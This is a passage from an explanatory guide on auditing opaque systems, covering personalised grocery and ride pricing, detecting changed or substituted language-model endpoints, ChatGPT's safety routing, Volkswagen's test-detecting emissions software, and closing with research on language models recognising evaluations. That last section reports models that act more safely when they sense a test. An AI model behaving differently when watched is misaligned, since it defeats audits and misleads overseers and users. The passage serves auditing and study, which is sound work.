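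Whether prices vary randomly or depend on personal data also affects how much the differences cost a family. Groundwork Collaborative multiplied the 7% variation by the $17,424 a year that, according to Instacart, a household of four spends on groceries, and got about $1,200. Instacart called this "completely wrong", partly because the tests were short and random. The figure fits the gap between a household that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest, which could happen if prices depended on personal data. But if Instacart randomly assigned each household to a new price group every week, most of the differences would cancel out. With a standard deviation of 2.5% per basket, a household's yearly spending would typically be within about $60 of the average.

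### An experiment that would decide it

To test whether personal data affects prices, a tester could randomly assign shopping histories to new accounts, as in the earlier example of conversations about debt and gardening. Researchers call test accounts they control "sock puppets". *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* notes that sock puppets allow more controlled causal tests than human volunteers and cost less at scale. But sock puppets that follow fixed rules behave too predictably to resemble real customers, so the paper uses AI agents.

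For groceries, the most informative history is one that suggests how much a person is willing to pay. A letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) quotes research by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on the signals that companies can use. They can infer "financial sensitivity" when a shopper sorts products from the lowest price to the highest, or puts an item in the cart without buying it. The tester could have half of the accounts behave like this for a month, while the other half buy expensive brands without comparing prices. All the accounts would then load the same basket from the same store at the same minute and do so again every day for several weeks. The possible explanations predict different results:

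| How the company chooses prices | Same account the next day | Same account in the next price test | Average prices for the two histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draw for each visit | Often different | Often different | Equal, apart from noise |
| Random buckets | The same | A new draw | Equal, apart from noise |
| Shopping history | The same | Usually high again or low again | Different |

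The tester can recognise a new price test because many accounts' prices change at once. The middle columns are only supporting evidence, because a company that reused the same hash for every test would keep each customer in the same random bucket. The last column is decisive because an account's history cannot affect which bucket it lands in if the assignment is truly random.

With a standard deviation of 2.5%, detecting a 1% difference in average basket totals takes about 98 accounts per history. Repeating the check daily during a single price test barely reduces this number, because an account that stays in its bucket provides the same information each day. If the company randomly assigns accounts to buckets four separate times, the tester can average four independent draws per account and needs about 25 accounts per history.

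To support Instacart's claim instead, the tester would need an equivalence test. Showing that the two histories lead to prices within 1% of each other would take about 107 accounts per history during a single price test.

Halfway through, the tester could also swap the two groups' behaviour. If history affects prices, the accounts that started out comparing prices should gradually lose any advantage or disadvantage they had. The swap takes little work and guards against unnoticed differences between the two groups.

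A negative result would apply only to the kinds of history the tester tried. An invented customer has no file at a data broker, so the experiment could not detect a price based on a real person's income or household size. Gardner and Gedye mention data from two large brokers, Acxiom and Epsilon. Testing for prices based on broker data would require real volunteers, whose files the tester cannot assign at random.

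### Audits of online shops and ride-hailing apps

The dispute over Instacart resembles an earlier one over Amazon. In September 2000, BBC News ran the headline "Amazon's old customers 'pay more'", and Amazon issued a statement about "random price testing" later that month. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to price discrimination, cites both.

Aniko Hannák, who led the study of search results described earlier, also audited online shops with Soeller and colleagues. Their 2014 paper, *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, covers ten general retailers and six hotel and car rental sites. They looked for price discrimination, where customers see different prices for the same product, and price steering, where customers see products in a different order.

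The auditors' findings on two travel sites resemble the Instacart case. According to Science News, Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users towards cheaper products and others towards more expensive ones in A/B tests. An affected user might well have suspected the site of judging their wealth. Expedia confirmed the testing, so the auditors did not have to rely on outside evidence alone.

Members of the same team later built a browser extension that lets shoppers check for personalised prices. When they tested it, they found little price discrimination but much more steering, according to Northeastern University's *New web tool helps online shoppers detect price discrimination on e-commerce sites*. The Instacart study could not have detected steering, because the researchers told everyone which products to buy.

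Ride prices are harder to audit because they also depend on supply and demand. Chen, Mislove and Wilson dealt with this in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015) by collecting data from 43 emulated copies of Uber's app for four weeks. They controlled all the copies, so real riders' habits could not account for the differences between them. They found that Uber's surge prices, the higher fares it charges when demand is high, depended heavily on time and place. In Manhattan, a rider could sometimes avoid the surcharge by waiting five minutes or walking a few blocks.

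Consumer Reports' June 2026 audit, *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, instead had 174 volunteers check fares on Uber and Lyft, and its results are harder to attribute to a cause. On 30 routes checked remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4%. Both companies acknowledge using individuals' personal data for promotions but deny using it to set base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute that denial.

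In one test, 37 volunteers recorded the price of the same Lyft ride in Atlanta during the same minute. Before discounts, some saw $12.92 or $12.94 and the others saw $14.99. Lyft may have split the volunteers into two price groups, but the same pattern would appear if it had changed the fare for everyone halfway through the minute. To tell which, each volunteer could have requested several quotes over the next few minutes. If Lyft had split them into groups, the same people would keep getting the higher fare, whereas if it had changed the fare, everyone would move to the new one at about the same time.

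Lyft also objected that dozens of people checking one route at once could have raised demand for it, so that the testers affected one another's prices. Experts whom Consumer Reports consulted thought a few dozen people were too few to matter in large cities. A tester could check by varying how many people request a quote at the same time.

The first published version of the audit gave the median gap as 49.8%. Uber then matched the anonymised data to its own records and found that three volunteers had made mistakes. One of them had priced rides booked in advance, which usually cost more, and removing that volunteer's five prices lowered the median gap to 42.4%. The gap between the highest and lowest group is very sensitive to such errors because a single wrong price can set the maximum for a route. A standard deviation, or the share of riders within a few per cent of the most common fare,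 would have changed less.

### The end of the price tests and the law on disclosure

On 22 December 2025, Instacart said it would immediately end the price tests retailers ran on its platform. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart still lets retailers and brands test discounts and promotions on customers. An auditor who repeated the 2025 study could therefore still find people paying different amounts for the same basket. Nobody can now run the deciding experiment on the original tests, because they have ended.

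Whether prices are random or personal has legal consequences in New York. The state's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires a company to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. By that wording, a test that assigns prices purely at random would not need the notice. A customer who sees the notice learns that personal data was used, but not which data or whether it raised or lowered the price.

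In January 2026, the New York Attorney General's office wrote to Instacart with concerns about the company's attempts to comply. The office said Instacart's disclosure was not "clear and conspicuous" and did not appear on the pages that showed prices, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*. *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the office also asked how Instacart had chosen the customers for its experiments. Instacart said it believed it was in full compliance.

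Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have gone further and banned some forms of personalised pricing. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) states that personalising prices without adequate disclosure probably breaks federal law if customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. The FTC also acknowledges that the extent of the practice "is not well understood".

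In October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target, Uber and Lyft, to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to document the data, tools and procedures it uses. Such records could show directly whether a company's software uses any customer information besides an account number to set prices.

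## Detecting a changed, substituted or rerouted model behind an API

Two people can also get different results from the same chatbot because of a fault that affects only one of them. In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. They became more frequent, and in late August the company began an investigation that found three separate bugs.

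The first bug began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing.

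The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this error until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The error occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on which calculations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so the error looked random to users even though it had fixed causes.

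Anthropic's own tests missed the drop in quality, partly because they were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. An outsider could have shown that quality fell, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Why a partial fault disappears in the average

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose that requests fail 25% of the time on the wrong servers and 5% of the time elsewhere. The fault then raises the average failure rate by 20 percentage points multiplied by the share of requests it affects. The sample-size formula used earlier gives the number of calls needed before and after the fault begins for an 80% chance of detecting it:

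| Requests on the wrong servers | Average failure rate | Calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5.16% | about 300,000 |
| 16% | 8.2% | about 940 |
| 100% (one user stuck on a wrong server) | 25% | about 50 |

Halving the share of affected requests roughly quadruples the number of calls needed to detect the fault. In the first weeks, almost no outside tester could have detected it from an average, but a user stuck on a wrong server could have demonstrated it in an afternoon. Complaints from a few users can therefore be valid even when the average looks normal, so it makes sense to test those users' sessions separately.

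A tester who doesn't know of an affected user can still use the stickiness. Suppose that 0.8% of sessions stay on a wrong server throughout. She opens 240 sessions, sends 50 requests in each, and flags any session with ten or more failures. A normal session averages 2.5 failures and a stuck one 12.5. This test finds a stuck session about 80% of the time, raises a false alarm about 4% of the time, and takes 12,000 requests instead of hundreds of thousands. It would not work if each request had its own 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, because every session would then have the same expected failure rate.

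The stray Thai words were easier to detect because a working model almost never produces them. If such a word appeared in one reply in 200, the rule of three implies that 600 calls would very probably include at least one, and a single example would be strong evidence of a fault. Testers looking for a partial fault should, whenever they can, choose a symptom that a working model almost never shows.

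### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Much the same thing happened again the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. It explained the change inside the product and reversed it on 7 April.
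- On 26 March, it began clearing the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn instead of once, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

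Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The second change was a hidden rule in the sense used here, although nobody intended it. A pause of more than an hour triggered it, so a tester who opened a fresh session for every call would never have seen it. To find it, she could have randomly assigned half of her sessions a 50-minute pause and the other half a 70-minute pause, then given them all the same next task.

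Developers who sent requests directly to Anthropic's API (application programming interface, which lets other software use the model) were unaffected. Running the same tasks through both the API and Claude Code could therefore have shown that the problem was in the product, not the model.

According to InfoQ (2026), Claude Code user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The postmortem does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms she found are consistent with it. A change in the kind of work people gave Claude could produce a similar shift between periods, so logs like these are most useful for suggesting which behaviour to test on a fixed set of tasks.

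### Monitoring an endpoint for changes

A customer who depends on a model can test it regularly instead of waiting for complaints. Each test targets an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves one named model. Running a large benchmark every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes.

The cheapest method uses the log probabilities of tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. It repeats this several times in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods' values across tokens. If "Hello" moved from −0.40 to −0.55 and "Hi" from −1.30 to −1.10, the statistic for those two tokens would be (0.15 + 0.20)/2, or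 0.175. A permutation test then shows whether ordinary fluctuation could explain the difference.

One token is enough because retraining or compressing a model usually changes nearly all its weights, which shifts the probabilities even for a prompt unrelated to the change. The researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some of them retrained on a single example. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.92 at separating altered models from originals, while Gao and colleagues' test, which compares whole replies, scored 0.67. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with whole replies.

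The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly.

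These 37 changes were large. The researchers counted a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0, meaning that token probabilities had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and was also far above that endpoint's usual fluctuation. Many smaller changes could have gone unnoticed. Not every large change matters to users, either. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

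The method would also have missed the start of Anthropic's fault, even if Anthropic's API had returned log probabilities. Each comparison used two windows of 24 hourly requests each. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 82% of windows contain no misrouted requests.

### Detecting changes from a few tokens

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the replies. It looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

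Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to a model becomes easier to detect on a prompt where the top tokens are tied, and harder to detect on any other prompt. Suppose two tokens lead all the others and their scores differ by d. At temperature T, the first has probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), so each appears half the time if they are tied. If an update moves d from 0 to 0.01, the first token's share rises only to 50.2% at T = 1, which is too small a change to notice. At T = 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, which a few calls would reveal. If the first token had already led by a full point, it would appear every time at the low temperature both before and after the update.

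Exact ties between the top two tokens should almost never happen, but rounding creates many of them. Noise from batching can then make the model output either token, even at temperature zero. To find prompts that produce such ties, called border inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. They record 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, then send each prompt three more times at every check.

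If the model is unchanged and a prompt splits evenly between two tokens, it will give the same token three times in a quarter of checks. All five prompts will do so together in only about one check in 1,000. After a change, most of the prompts settle on a single token.

In tests on altered open models, this method scored 0.90 on the same scale and cost $2.20 a year. The best other method that also used only replies scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a survey of 131 commercial endpoints, 78% had at least one border input. The researchers had earlier monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

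One of the eight detections has outside confirmation. The provider Together AI recorded in its public changelog that on 29 January it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two more detections, at other providers, involved a DeepSeek model that Together AI also replaced that month. This suggests, but doesn't show, that those providers replaced it too.

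Border inputs are so sensitive that a new graphics processor or a software update can break the tie between two tokens, just as retraining can. An alarm is therefore a reason to run a slower test of quality, not evidence that quality has fallen. The tester must also be able to set the temperature, which some recent models do not allow. On a server that always gives identical replies at temperature zero, no prompt would produce two different tokens, so the tester would have to use a slightly higher temperature.

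### Comparing an endpoint with the real model

Monitoring can show that an endpoint has changed since the first check, but not whether it was running the advertised model at that point. To find out, the tester needs a reference to compare it with, such as her own copy of the model if the weights are public.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes one way to use such a copy. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 replies to each prompt with her own copy. She scores every reply by how low its tokens tend to rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens. She then ranks the service's reply by score among the copy's 100 replies to the same prompt.

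If both run the same model with the same settings, the service's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so about 10 of the 100 replies should land in the most surprising tenth. If 10 of the replies came from another model and all landed there, the total would be about 19. The test checks whether all 100 positions are spread evenly.

The test's power, averaged over every possible share of substituted replies from none to all, was between 0.39 and 0.64 for versions compressed to 4 bits. For 8-bit versions of two of the three models, it was 0.05, the same as the false-alarm rate. The test was much better at finding a hidden system prompt meant to disable a model's safety training, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

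On commercial services, the test found clear differences in a small Llama model at two providers, but little difference in a Mistral model at a third. A second test, which compared text character by character, detected a difference in the Mistral model's output every time. The provider's software had dropped a space from the start of each reply, and when the researchers restored it, the second test's detection rate fell from 100% to 21%.

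### Allowing for legitimate differences in serving

Other differences between providers can cause the same problem as the missing space. Honest providers use different default temperatures, exclude different numbers of unlikely tokens, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. Gao and colleagues' two trusted versions of each model cannot cover all these choices, so an honest provider could still fail their test.

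*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider secretly answers only some requests with a cheaper model. Its null hypothesis covers a list of legitimate set-ups. The test assumes that a change in settings shifts all replies slightly, while a substitute model makes individual replies very unusual.

For each reply, the tester's own copy of the advertised model calculates

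z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t (minus the log of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise the model expects there, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. A typical reply has a z near 0. The tester then looks for the temperature at which the z values of all the replies add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, she counts the replies whose z is still above 3.

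To set the threshold, she generates replies with 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups. For each set-up, she finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay at or below, then takes the highest of these counts. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 in 200.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest from the providers' documentation and a short check. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then built mixtures in which 10% of the replies came from a substitute model. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request.

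The exceptions include the most tempting substitute, the previous release of the same model, in this case Qwen3.6-27B. When it supplied 10% of short replies, the test detected the substitution only 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served it. With longer replies from the developer's own platform, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older model. Endpoints serving a model with weights compressed to 4 bits also passed almost every audit of short replies.

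When their thresholds allowed for the same list of set-ups, the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the 10% substitutions in short replies. Mei and colleagues had adapted both tests, so the comparison may favour their own method, but the result fits the loss of power that Karvonen and colleagues found when they allowed for harmless differences.

The test's result also depends on which set-ups the tester accepts as legitimate. When the researchers left repetition penalties and similar settings off the list of accepted set-ups, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

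### Resellers of official models

For models such as GPT-5, whose weights are secret, the tester's only reference is the official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used official APIs as the reference for auditing "shadow APIs", services that resell access to official models without saying how they obtain it, often in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three in depth, testing eight models on each (24 endpoints).

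The researchers mainly used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services' DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before answering. On six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap was correct 96% of the time. However, they had chosen the substitutions in that test to resemble those they had already found.

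Fingerprints and performance did not always agree. A fingerprint shows the nearest match, which is not necessarily the model that replied. Two services' GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, which is of similar size, got 3% on that test, so a 9-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have produced those answers. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or a hidden system prompt may have made GPT-5's replies look like another model's.

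The opposite also happened with Gemini-2.5-flash. On all three services, it had the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The three scores were within a percentage point of one another, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps a common supplier or a setting that all three handled the same way.

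A buyer should test both the model's identity and its performance, using hard questions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on a set of science questions and GPT-4o-mini scored 45%, so that benchmark would hardly have revealed the substitution of one for the other. The gap was wider on the mathematics test, where they scored 3% and 14% respectively.

The access that each method needs largely determines who can use it:

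| Method | What the tester needs | What a normal result cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, which 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned | A substitution before monitoring began, rare misrouting, or a change that affects only later tokens |
| Border inputs | Control of the temperature and a visible first token | The same |
| Rank-based test | The advertised model's weights and a computer that can run them | 8-bit compression, or a small share of substituted replies |
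| API-TAIL | The weights and a list of legitimate settings | Substitution by a close relative, or compression |
| Fingerprinting | Answers from many known models | The right model with weaker settings |

### How users found ChatGPT's safety routing

The tests above mostly check for changes that affect all topics alike. An operator can also choose a model based on what the user writes, and a monitor that sends only the letter "x" will never detect this.

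In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some of their messages went to a model they had not selected. In the forum thread *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user asked why replies in a conversation set to GPT-4o were labeled "GPT-5 used". On 27 September, users on X reported that the technical data sent with ChatGPT's replies listed a model that was not in the menu, gpt-5-chat-safety.

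Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and the model name recorded with each. Some rerouted messages showed no sign of distress. The most informative evidence is a pair of similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.)

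OpenAI confirmed the routing the next day. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company had started testing a system that may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics". Turley said that the system routes each message separately and that the switch is temporary.

OpenAI had already announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. But the example it gave was "acute distress", a much narrower condition than the one Turley described. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not very clear when a switch had happened.

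Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is a poor check on an earlier reply, because the question is a new message and may go to a different model. Asking might even cause a switch, since Lex found that questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered the router, according to The Decoder.

### Separating a topic rule from a fault

Without OpenAI's confirmation, the switches could have been a fault like Anthropic's. The two explanations make different predictions, which match those for chatbots A, B and C at the start:

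| Cause of the switch | One message repeated in one session | The same message in many new sessions | Emotional and neutral versions in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request can go astray independently | Some replies affected | Some replies affected | Both versions affected equally often |
| A session sticks to a wrong server | Nearly all replies affected or nearly none | Some sessions affected | Both versions affected, in the same sessions |
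| The operator routes by topic | All replies affected or none | All sessions affected or none | Only the emotional version affected |

To check whether an API reroutes emotional messages to a safety model, a tester writes ten neutral messages and an emotional version of each, with the same request and about the same length. She sends all twenty in random order, each in a new conversation, and records the model name. If the safety model answers all ten emotional messages and none of the neutral ones, the p-value is 1 in 184,756.

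Lex's pair comes close to this design, but each message appears only once. The second message also adds praise, a name and the word "now", and it came at a different point in the conversation. Lex concluded that the router reacts to users who treat the chatbot as a companion. To test that, one could send four versions of the request (with praise, with the name, with both and with neither) many times each.

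Matching the lengths of the messages matters because a fault can also depend on the input. Anthropic's first bug involved servers meant for long inputs, and a company that chooses servers by input length might send a long emotional message and a short neutral one to different servers. If the effect disappears once the lengths match, the topic was not the cause.

The tester should also use several accounts, because OpenAI was still testing the system and may have included only some users. An account outside that group would show no switching.

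Rerouting is harder to detect when the service hides the model's name, because emotional and neutral messages should get different replies even from the same model. The tester can end every message with the same unrelated task, such as picking a number from 1 to 100, and compare only the answers to that. Different models tend to pick different numbers, but the preceding text may also affect the choice, so she should send the same messages to each candidate model through its API for reference. If the emotional messages produce one model's usual pattern of numbers and the neutral ones produce another's, the service is probably routing messages by topic.

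## Auditing a system that may recognise the test

A service that reacts to emotional messages can also react to signs that someone is testing it. Google, for instance, could have detected AdFisher's automated browsers and treated them differently from people's. If those signs appear in every input the tester sends but not in ordinary use, she has no comparison group, and a clean result is weak evidence about what other people get.

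Volkswagen's diesel vehicles are the best-documented case of a system that recognised a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 of them with software that turned emission controls fully on only during official tests. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

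Regulators test a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published pattern of speeds, so anyone can repeat the test. The main US test lasts about 31 minutes and simulates a 17.8 km city trip.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the software from the code in the cars' engine computers and from technical documents. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure 2,000 metres above sea level. Nearly every start meets these conditions.

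The software then tracked how far the car had travelled over time and compared this with pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distances that would fit a known test at each moment. A car that covered 30 km in 31 minutes, for example, would exceed the upper limit for the US city test. Once the car had gone outside every pair of curves (seven in a 2009 version), the software switched to its road settings. Timers and a count of engine revolutions could also trigger the switch.

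The software therefore kept the car in test mode until the driving ruled out a test. This default was safer for Volkswagen, because a car that used its road settings during a test might fail it. But in a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that parts had begun to fail in customers' cars around 2012. Its engineers suspected that this happened because the cars stayed in test mode too long on the road.

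Volkswagen changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check of the steering wheel, because drivers do not steer during a dynamometer test. Contag and colleagues found that code from December 2014 used a turn of more than 20 degrees lasting over a second to help rule out a test. Volkswagen employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

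### What the road measurements showed

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars through California with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens. The table gives their average NOx emissions in grams per kilometre, for which the legal limit was 0.043:

| | Volkswagen A | Volkswagen B | Third car |
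|---|---|---|---|
| Official city test, in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | Not tested |
| San Francisco | Not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

On the road, Volkswagen A emitted 28 to 68 times as much as in the laboratory, and Volkswagen B 22 to 51 times as much. Error in the portable equipment cannot explain the difference. When Thompson and colleagues tested Volkswagen B in the laboratory, the portable equipment measured 0.015 g/km and the laboratory's own instruments measured 0.018 g/km. Neither car had a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. The third car, which cleaned its exhaust in a similar way to Volkswagen B, stayed near the limit except in the hills, so compliance was possible on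 ordinary roads.

These results showed that emissions differed between the laboratory and the road, but not why. Thompson and colleagues suggested that Volkswagen B might have too small a catalyst or be saving the fluid that removes NOx. The same car met the limit on flat stretches of a long motorway trip with cruise control on.

Many other diesel cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. According to the University of Michigan, the British, French and German governments later tested almost 150 models on the road, and about 90% exceeded a limit they had met in the laboratory. Their makers did not deny reducing the emission controls, but claimed that legal exemptions allowed it.

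### Why repeating the laboratory test could not help

Thompson and colleagues report two laboratory runs for Volkswagen A and three for Volkswagen B, with standard deviations of only 0.006 and 0.002 g/km. A thousand more runs would have given a more precise estimate of emissions during a test, but would not have shown what the cars emit on the road, because every run followed a pattern that the software recognised. No statistical correction can fix this, since the data contain no observations without that pattern.

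An auditor might have detected the software in a laboratory by warming up the engine and then driving the segments of the official test in a different order. The engine would do almost the same work, but the distance covered at each moment would change. If those distances differed enough from every stored curve, the software would switch to its road settings and emissions would jump. Hills or traffic could not explain the jump, because the car would still be in the laboratory.

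After the scandal, the EPA added screening for such software to its checks, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) announced enhanced test procedures for diesel cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research organisation that had commissioned the road study, later published a seven-step method for finding suspicious settings by testing only the vehicle. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a demonstration on two Mercedes cars.

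Volkswagen learned of the road results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for them, including driving patterns and technical problems. The regulators then threatened not to approve its 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer. The outside measurements had revealed the discrepancy, but it took regulators 17 months and the threat of a sales ban to learn its cause.

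### How often language models recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked, for example, whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured a model's performance. Scores use the same scale as the change-detection studies, where 0.5 is chance. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model rates the test as more test-like 89% of the time.

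The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among each company's models, the newest one tested scored highest at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Li and colleagues recount that Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 among nine models in 2025, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it raises the subject unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% of cases to 2.3%. An auditor who only searched the transcripts for such mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware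 of tests.

A model may also distinguish tests from real use internally without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises tests is a problem for an auditor, even if it recognises every one, only if it also behaves differently in them. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, which corresponds to a score of 0.80. It reveals private data in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. An audit will find a rate of 1%, while the true rate for users is 4%. Sending more test requests will make the 1% estimate more precise but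 will not correct this error.

The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no real consequences.

Some of the evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave is only correlational. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. But a crude scenario might both look like a test and make the right choice obvious. To separate these effects, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

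According to the same paper, Schoen and colleagues in 2025 inserted or removed remarks about being evaluated in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and the rate of covert actions changed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that changed models' internal activity instead, including one by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which strengthening or suppressing the signals linked to test awareness shifted safety-related behaviour. These results show that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but not how much it distorts any particular audit, because the changes the researchers imposed may be larger than those a real test produces.

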